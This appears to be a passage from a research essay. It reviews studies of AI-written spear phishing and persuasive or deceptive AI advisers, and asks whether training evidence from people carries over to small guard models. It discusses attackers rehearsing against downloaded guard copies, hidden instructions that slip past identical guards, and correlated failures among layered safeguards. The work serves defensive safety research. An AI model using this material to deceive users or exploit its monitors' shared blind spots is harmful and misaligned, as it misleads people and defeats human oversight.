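### Phishing emails written for one person

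For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers from universities and nearby areas. The volunteers thought they had signed up for targeted marketing, and each randomly received one of four kinds of email. The researchers adapted the first from ordinary spam. Human experts wrote the second, and everyone in that group got the same email about research jobs. For the third, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, built a profile and wrote a personal email without human help. The fourth came from the same tool, but a person could correct its work.

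*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Openly available models wrote personalised emails for about three cents each. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, with five minutes to research and two to write each one.

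The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

| Kind of email | University volunteers | TU Braunschweig staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by AI | 54% | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by AI with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (personal) |

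The smaller study had only about 25 people in each group, so each 54% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 72%, which is too wide to rank the AI against the experts. In the larger study, the AI did clearly worse than the expert, perhaps because it relied on weaker models.

Everyone in the larger study had been offered some training. The university runs regular phishing tests, and a week before the first emails it warned staff of an upcoming test and sent them links to training materials. The expert still fooled about a quarter of recipients (95% interval 17% to 34%), roughly six times the rate for generic emails. Training may have helped, but the study had no untrained group with which to measure the effect.

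Czybik and colleagues suggest that training works against generic emails but less well against personalized ones. Generic emails fooled about 4% of staff in their study, down from 5.3% and 7.0% in two campaigns in 2024. But the researchers acknowledge that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the fall.

The conclusion that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate is probably too strong as well. The researchers sent most of the generic emails to employees they had found nothing about online. Among employees with public information, generic emails succeeded 3.3% to 7.6% of the time, depending on the group, so personalisation probably came closer to doubling the rate.

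*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the smaller study, argues that awareness training is unlikely to offer enough protection against AI phishing. That may be right, but the argument rests on earlier research into ordinary training, and the paper's own experiment did not test any training.

Personal details help an attacker only if they are accurate and specific. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that the workers knew were fake. With each extra level of detail, such as the person's responsibilities or a coworker's name, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28%, so three extra levels would roughly double the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. About 93% of the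 workers were somewhat or very confident that they could spot phishing.

### Persuasive AI against people with money at stake

A skilled deceiver has more opportunity to mislead someone in a conversation than in an email. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On average, the partner argued for the wrong answer on half of the questions, chosen at random. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

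| Partner | Followed honest advice | Followed deceptive advice | Accuracy with honest advice | Accuracy with deceptive advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Deception by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, almost twice as much as human deception did, even though quiz takers were paid for correct answers. Current models are far more capable than this one. But AI does not always persuade better than people. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it was deceptive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary greatly between studies, largely because of context.

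People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they are shown the right answers. In the first of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five science and reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. Depending on the student, the model argued for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they had picked a question on which the student was unsure.

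The students had learned something about the model advising them, but not how to judge its arguments. On the fifth question, the model was at least as persuasive when arguing for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (76%). After four honest conversations, it talked 96% of students into a false answer, though only 24 students were in that group. A manipulator could therefore gain by being honest at first and lying later.

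Without feedback, even the adviser's record made little difference. Across the experiments, a consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. Outside a laboratory, people often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out whether the advice was good.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

People may catch more lies after training because they have become better at distinguishing lies from truths, which is called discernment, or because they have become more likely to disbelieve everything they hear.

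A worked example shows the difference. *In their own words* cites a meta-analysis of 206 studies in which 24,483 untrained people judged whether others were lying. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they were right 54% of the time when half the statements were lies. The two trained groups below are invented.

| Group | Lies caught | Truths believed | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
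| Before training | 47% | 61% | 54% | 0.20 |
| After training, more suspicious | 60% | 48% | 54% | 0.20 |
| After training, more discerning | 60% | 61% | 60.5% | 0.53 |

The last column is a standard measure of discernment from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of lies caught) − z(share of truths wrongly called lies)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means someone cannot tell lies from truths at all.

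Both invented groups catch 60% of lies, so they would score the same on a test containing only lies. Phishing trials that count only clicks on lures have this weakness, because they do not measure whether trained staff also ignore genuine emails.

Suspicion does the most harm when lies are rare. If 10 in 1,000 messages are deceptive, the more suspicious group catches about one more deceptive message than it did before training, but wrongly doubts nearly 130 more honest ones.

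The quiz by Liu and colleagues included both honest and deceptive advice, so it can separate the two effects. People followed honest advice about 50 percentage points more often than deceptive advice when their partner was human, but only 43 points more often when it was Claude. Practice seemed to improve their discernment. Over the ten questions, people became less likely to follow Claude's deceptive advice, by about 1.6 points per question, but their likelihood of following its honest advice did not change significantly. Claude's overall advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, so some of it remained at the end.

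### Training people to recognise lies and manipulation

Some lie-detection training teaches people to recognise the cues that liars give away in their faces and words. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* tested this with older adults, who became better at recognising the cues but no better at detecting deceit. The researchers suggest that participants may not have applied what they learned, or that their improvement may have been too small to make a difference.

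*I Told You So!* similarly found that people who knew more of the valid verbal cues were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. The researchers think asking strategic questions or checking a statement against independent evidence may help more. These methods could be useful against a skilled liar because they do not depend on the liar giving anything away.

Whether a lie is detected may depend more on the liar's skill than on the listener's. In two studies, *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* found that differences between liars explained more of the variation in detection than differences between judges. Some earlier studies may have reported skilled judges only because the liars were easy to catch. A training course could seem effective for the same reason if its final test uses clumsy liars.

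Another approach is to prepare people for particular kinds of manipulation before they meet them. Psychologists call this inoculation, or "prebunking". *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes two parts: a warning that someone may try to mislead people, and a rebuttal of what that person is likely to claim. Some versions rebut one false claim, while others teach people to recognize a general technique, such as an appeal to emotion.

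Inoculation may help people resist arguments it did not cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis found this effect. It would matter against a skilled manipulator, who can change arguments when one fails, although people can resist an argument without judging it correctly.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked for a general rise in suspicion, which other recent studies had found after inoculation. People who had practised thinking about accuracy became slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, with an effect size of 0.11, about half of what researchers usually call small. Their judgements of true statements stayed about the same, so the gain looks like discernment, but they did not improve on false statements that supported climate action.

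### Warnings and advice about persuasive AI

A short warning can have a larger effect in conversations with AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI trying to change their minds. Some first read that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade made it less persuasive.

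The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. This makes a general rise in suspicion less likely but does not rule it out, because nobody talked to an AI giving balanced information. The experiments also could not show whether people reached better conclusions or just changed their opinions less, because there were no correct answers to check political opinions against.

The warning's effect did not differ significantly between topics or between the two studies. One study used GPT-4.1 and the other used the newer Grok 4.5. This is mildly encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to the two models, and the topics differed too. Orchinik and Rand did not compare more and less persuasive versions of an AI on the same topic.

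*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 120 people in which an AI adviser with a hidden goal tried to steer decisions such as which candidate to hire or where to invest. The adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker AI watched the conversation and privately warned the user about manipulation, the success rate fell to 30.4%.

The second AI also reduced honest advisers' success by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes mistook a fair discussion of two candidates for steering. Users therefore became somewhat more suspicious, but harmful influence fell about four times as much as honest advisers' success did. The second AI helped users during the conversation, so this result does not show that people would do as well alone after training.

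### Whether expertise protects people

There is little evidence that knowing a subject makes it easier to notice a false argument, though it should. Most questions in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were about physics, logic and probability. People who scored high on "need for cognition" resisted persuasion best, but that measures how much someone enjoys thinking hard, not how much they know about a subject.

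Few of the participants were probably specialists, since the first two experiments recruited psychology undergraduates. The researchers also chose questions that people often get wrong, and students in the first experiment averaged 49% before any advice, about the same as guessing. A physicist who knew the answer might have done much better.

Confidence made people harder to persuade. In the first experiment, each extra 10 points of initial confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by about 11%. But confidence also makes people harder to correct when they are wrong. Across the four experiments, true arguments had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident.

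There is even less evidence about security knowledge. About 28% of the volunteers in the study by Heiding and colleagues worked or studied in technology and computer science, but the researchers did not compare their click rates with those of the other volunteers. Each group had only about seven such volunteers, so a comparison would have shown little.

At TU Braunschweig, employees with the most public information about them clicked on 6.3% of the personalised AI emails, compared with more than 12% for those with less. They may have been more experienced with suspicious email. But the AI also used less of the available detail when it had a long profile, so it may have written them worse emails. Neither study shows whether a security specialist would resist a skilled attacker better than a novice.

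### The experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied both people's training and the skill of the person or AI deceiving them. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) varied only the training. In its small university pilot, people who took a personalised course did better than those who took a commercial one. Czybik and colleagues varied only the attacker. Workplace trials with easy and hard lures come closest to varying both, but an email about holiday allowances may fool people because of its subject, even if its author has little skill.

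A better experiment would randomly give employees a course, a plain reminder or nothing. It would also randomly assign each person a weak AI, a strong AI or a human expert as the attacker. All attackers would get the same information about their targets and the same number of attempts. Some of the attacks should use methods that the course left out. Employees should also receive genuine messages that they need to act on, so that researchers can measure how well they tell these from attacks. Recording each person's security experience beforehand would allow a fair comparison of specialists and novices.

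For one kind of training and two levels of attacker, the analysis could use

logit(failure) = a + b × T + c × S + d × T × S

where T is 1 for trained people and 0 for others, and S is 1 for a skilled attacker and 0 for an unskilled one. Training changes the log odds of failure by b against the unskilled attacker and by b + d against the skilled one. If b is negative and d is positive, training helps less against skill.

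The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a skilled attacker fools 24% of untrained people and training prevents one failure in eight, as it did at UC San Diego Health. The failure rate would fall to 21%, and researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At seven minutes per email, a human expert would need about 700 hours to write to all 6,000. At the cost in the TU Braunschweig study, AI could do it for about $180. Estimating d would take even more people, because it compares how much training helps against two kinds of attacker.

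## Whether evidence about trained people carries over to small guard models

It is tempting to use what is known about trained people to predict how small guard models will fare against capable attackers. The hopeful version of this argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Security training makes people with little expertise hard for more skilled manipulators to deceive.
2. A small guard model with adversarial training resembles such a person in the ways that matter.
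3. Therefore, training can make up for a small guard's lack of capability.

A pessimist can argue the reverse, that because training barely helps people and a small guard resembles a trained person, training will barely help small guards.

Both the pessimistic and the hopeful argument assume that guard models respond to training as people do. Howe and colleagues used five rounds of adversarial training to cut an attack's success rate against classifiers from above 90% to below 20%, so the pessimistic conclusion is wrong for at least some attacks. Either training helps people much more than the phishing trials suggest, or guards and people respond to it differently. If they respond differently, the hopeful argument fails too, even if its conclusion is true.

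### What the trials of people support

The hopeful argument depends on training making people hard to deceive. At UC San Diego Health, training prevented only about one failure in eight, even against template phishing emails. TU Braunschweig had offered training to all its staff, yet personalized emails written by an expert still fooled 24% of those who received them. No trial has shown how much training helps against a manipulator as skilled as that expert.

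The pessimist's premise is also too strong. Employees at UC San Diego Health completed only 24% of their lessons, so the trial is better evidence of how organisations deliver training than of how much people can learn. At a Dutch ministry, information and a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share of employees who gave away their passwords.

### Practice and attention

A guard model is trained on far more attacks than an employee is. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, each training round added 200 newly attacked examples, so five rounds added 1,000. An employee who received one simulated phishing email a month would need 83 years to see that many. The smallest classifier was trained for 60 rounds, which added 12,000 attacked examples.

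An employee can also close a training page without reading it, whereas training software adjusts a classifier's parameters in response to its training examples. The classifier may still learn the wrong pattern. Small classifiers trained on texts with gibberish at the end did much worse when the gibberish appeared elsewhere.

The two kinds of training also seem to work differently. Lain and colleagues concluded from their six-week study that employees fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, so a reminder helps them.

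The earlier 15-month study by Lain and colleagues fits this explanation. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the simulated phishing emails, and 32% clicked on at least one of the eight they received. If everyone had been equally likely to click, roughly 35% would have clicked at least once, allowing for the warnings on some emails. So the clicks were spread across many employees rather than coming mainly from a small, gullible minority, as one would expect if almost anyone can make a mistake on a busy day.

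A guard model applies the same parameters to every prompt regardless of workload, so reminders don't help it, and all the benefit of its training must come from the examples. In people, the content of the training seems to contribute little, so the size of the training effect in people is a poor guide to its size in guard models.

A guard's lack of lapses also has a disadvantage. If it misses a prompt, it will generally keep missing that prompt until its developer updates it, whereas an employee who falls for an email on Monday might recognise the same email on Tuesday.

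### One question or a whole job

An employee's work includes opening attachments and following managers' instructions, so an employee who treated every email as a likely attack would do the job badly. A guard model has only one question to answer, so its training can concentrate on that question, as it did for the small guard that Sharma and colleagues built.

However, a narrow question can require broad knowledge, and that guard raised many false alarms on graduate-level chemistry questions. An employee who doubts an email can call the supposed sender or ask a colleague, but a guard usually has only the text. A skilled manipulator who makes the text look harmless therefore faces fewer other checks.

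### Rehearsing against an exact copy

An attacker who downloads a guard can practise on an exact copy of it. The strongest attack Howe and colleagues used could test up to 16,384 versions of a single text (128 at each of 128 steps).

Nobody could send an employee 16,384 versions of an email and measure after each one how close the employee came to clicking. A phisher can practise on other people, but those people only resemble the target. Failed attempts on the target may also make that person more suspicious or lead to a report.

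Keeping the guard private removes much of this advantage. The phishing trials cannot show how much difference this makes, because none of their attackers could copy an employee.

### Identical copies fail together

Companies run many copies of the same guard, and a prompt that gets past one copy will get past the others. An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose ten checkers each miss 30% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same attack is

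0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. If the ten checkers are identical, they all miss 30% of the time, so the last nine add nothing.

Most real groups of checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checkers that see the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

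p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The next table applies this to the invented checkers. The figures for ten checkers also assume that some attacks are harder to catch than others, with difficulty following a beta distribution, and that the checkers otherwise err independently.

| Correlation between misses | Two checkers both miss | All ten miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.0006% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.6% |
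| 0.56 | 21% | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes it about a thousand times more likely that all ten miss.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who recommend layered safeguards usually assume, without measuring, that the layers fail independently. In their own tests, they attacked each layer separately and counted the harmful requests that got past every layer. In every comparison precise enough to tell, this count underestimated how many got through the whole system. The layers' failures were correlated, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that particular pairs of safeguards shared weaknesses beyond this.

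Employees differ from one another, unlike copies of a guard model. In the 15-month study, those who often used computers for varied work reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails, while those who mostly used one specialised program reported about 8%. Even the least-reported email drew 832 reports from 14,733 employees, or about 6%. At that rate, if people report independently, an email sent to 100 employees has only a 0.3% chance of going unreported.

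Suppose 1,000 AI agents use the same guard, and an attacker places the same hidden instruction where all of them will read it. If one copy of the guard misses the instruction, so do the other 999, and none raises an alarm. An operator could have a different guard check 1% of the traffic, which would include about ten copies of the attack, but the second guard would probably catch all ten or none.

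One advantage of identical copies is that a single update can fix all of them, whereas employees have to learn one at a time.

### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using several different guards avoids exact duplication, but different language models tend to make similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this called CAPA, short for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

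CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, then add up the results. The measure uses the average over all the questions. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has n options, then

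expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a positive value means they agree more often.

For example, two guards that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of prompts if their errors were independent, and both would be wrong on 1%. If they are both wrong on 5% instead, they agree on 90%, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

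Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

They also had nine models judge whether answers from 39 others were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This suggests that an output guard built from the protected model, or from a close relative, might be too lenient with it. But the judges were marking exam answers for correctness, which is different from judging whether an answer is harmful.

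*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. If guards have only two possible verdicts, two wrong verdicts on the same prompt are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often the guards are wrong on the same prompts.

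### How many independent opinions a panel provides

Other researchers have converted the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used this formula for nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence related to another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used it for models that chose the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between three models' forecasts, and the last row of the table shows the result of applying the formula to them.

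| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Choosing only the best model from each family did not help, and having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues found that training the same model a second time from a different random starting point added only about 0.1 to the effective number of judges.

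People's errors appear to be less alike than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was typically 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, about twice as many as the nine models. However, this comparison favours people, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them made could never count as an error.

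These studies mostly concern panels that vote, and a vote can lose the benefit of a panel's diversity. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An operator can instead block a prompt whenever any guard objects, as a company can act on one employee's report, but then any guard's false alarm blocks a harmless prompt.

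Small models may be useful here because they make different mistakes from large ones. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The leading models were wrong on about 11% of items and the small ones on about 34%. By the formula for two checkers, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, and two leading models on about 5.3%. As a second judge, a small model would therefore catch slightly more of a leading model's errors than another leading model would.

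A guard that was wrong a third of the time would raise far too many false alarms, so this design isn't worth copying. But specialised training can make a small guard much more accurate, and the guard may still make different errors from the protected model. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a separate guard caught more attacks than either did alone.

None of the studies of judges and forecasters used an attacker looking for mistakes the models share. Such an attacker could make joint failures much more common than they are on ordinary questions. Guards could also be more alike than general-purpose models are if their developers train them on the same public prompts.

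### Which inferences survive

The phishing trials don't support the idea that training can make up for a small guard's lack of capability. Tests on models support it better. Panfilov and colleagues found that some early Llama models resisted far more capable attackers, probably because of their safety training, and Howe and colleagues made even tiny classifiers robust to a known attack. Neither these tests nor the trials of people show whether training would also help when a capable attacker invents something new.

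Similarly, the small effect of phishing training on employees doesn't imply that training a guard model will also do little. Phishing training does little partly because employees skip it or already know what it teaches, and neither problem applies to a guard. The success of adversarial training also doesn't suggest that companies should send their staff more simulated phishing emails, since no employee could work through as many examples as a guard does in training.

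A defender who rarely fails on any one attempt can still fail eventually, as nearly a third of employees did over eight emails. This narrower warning does carry over to guard models, because it depends on repetition and not on human psychology. It may be more serious for them, since an attacker can test prompts in private and then use a successful one against every copy of the guard.

The finding that employees can protect one another carries over to guard models only when the guards have different weaknesses. An operator who adds a second checker for this benefit has to measure how often both miss the same attack, rather than just multiply their separate miss rates.
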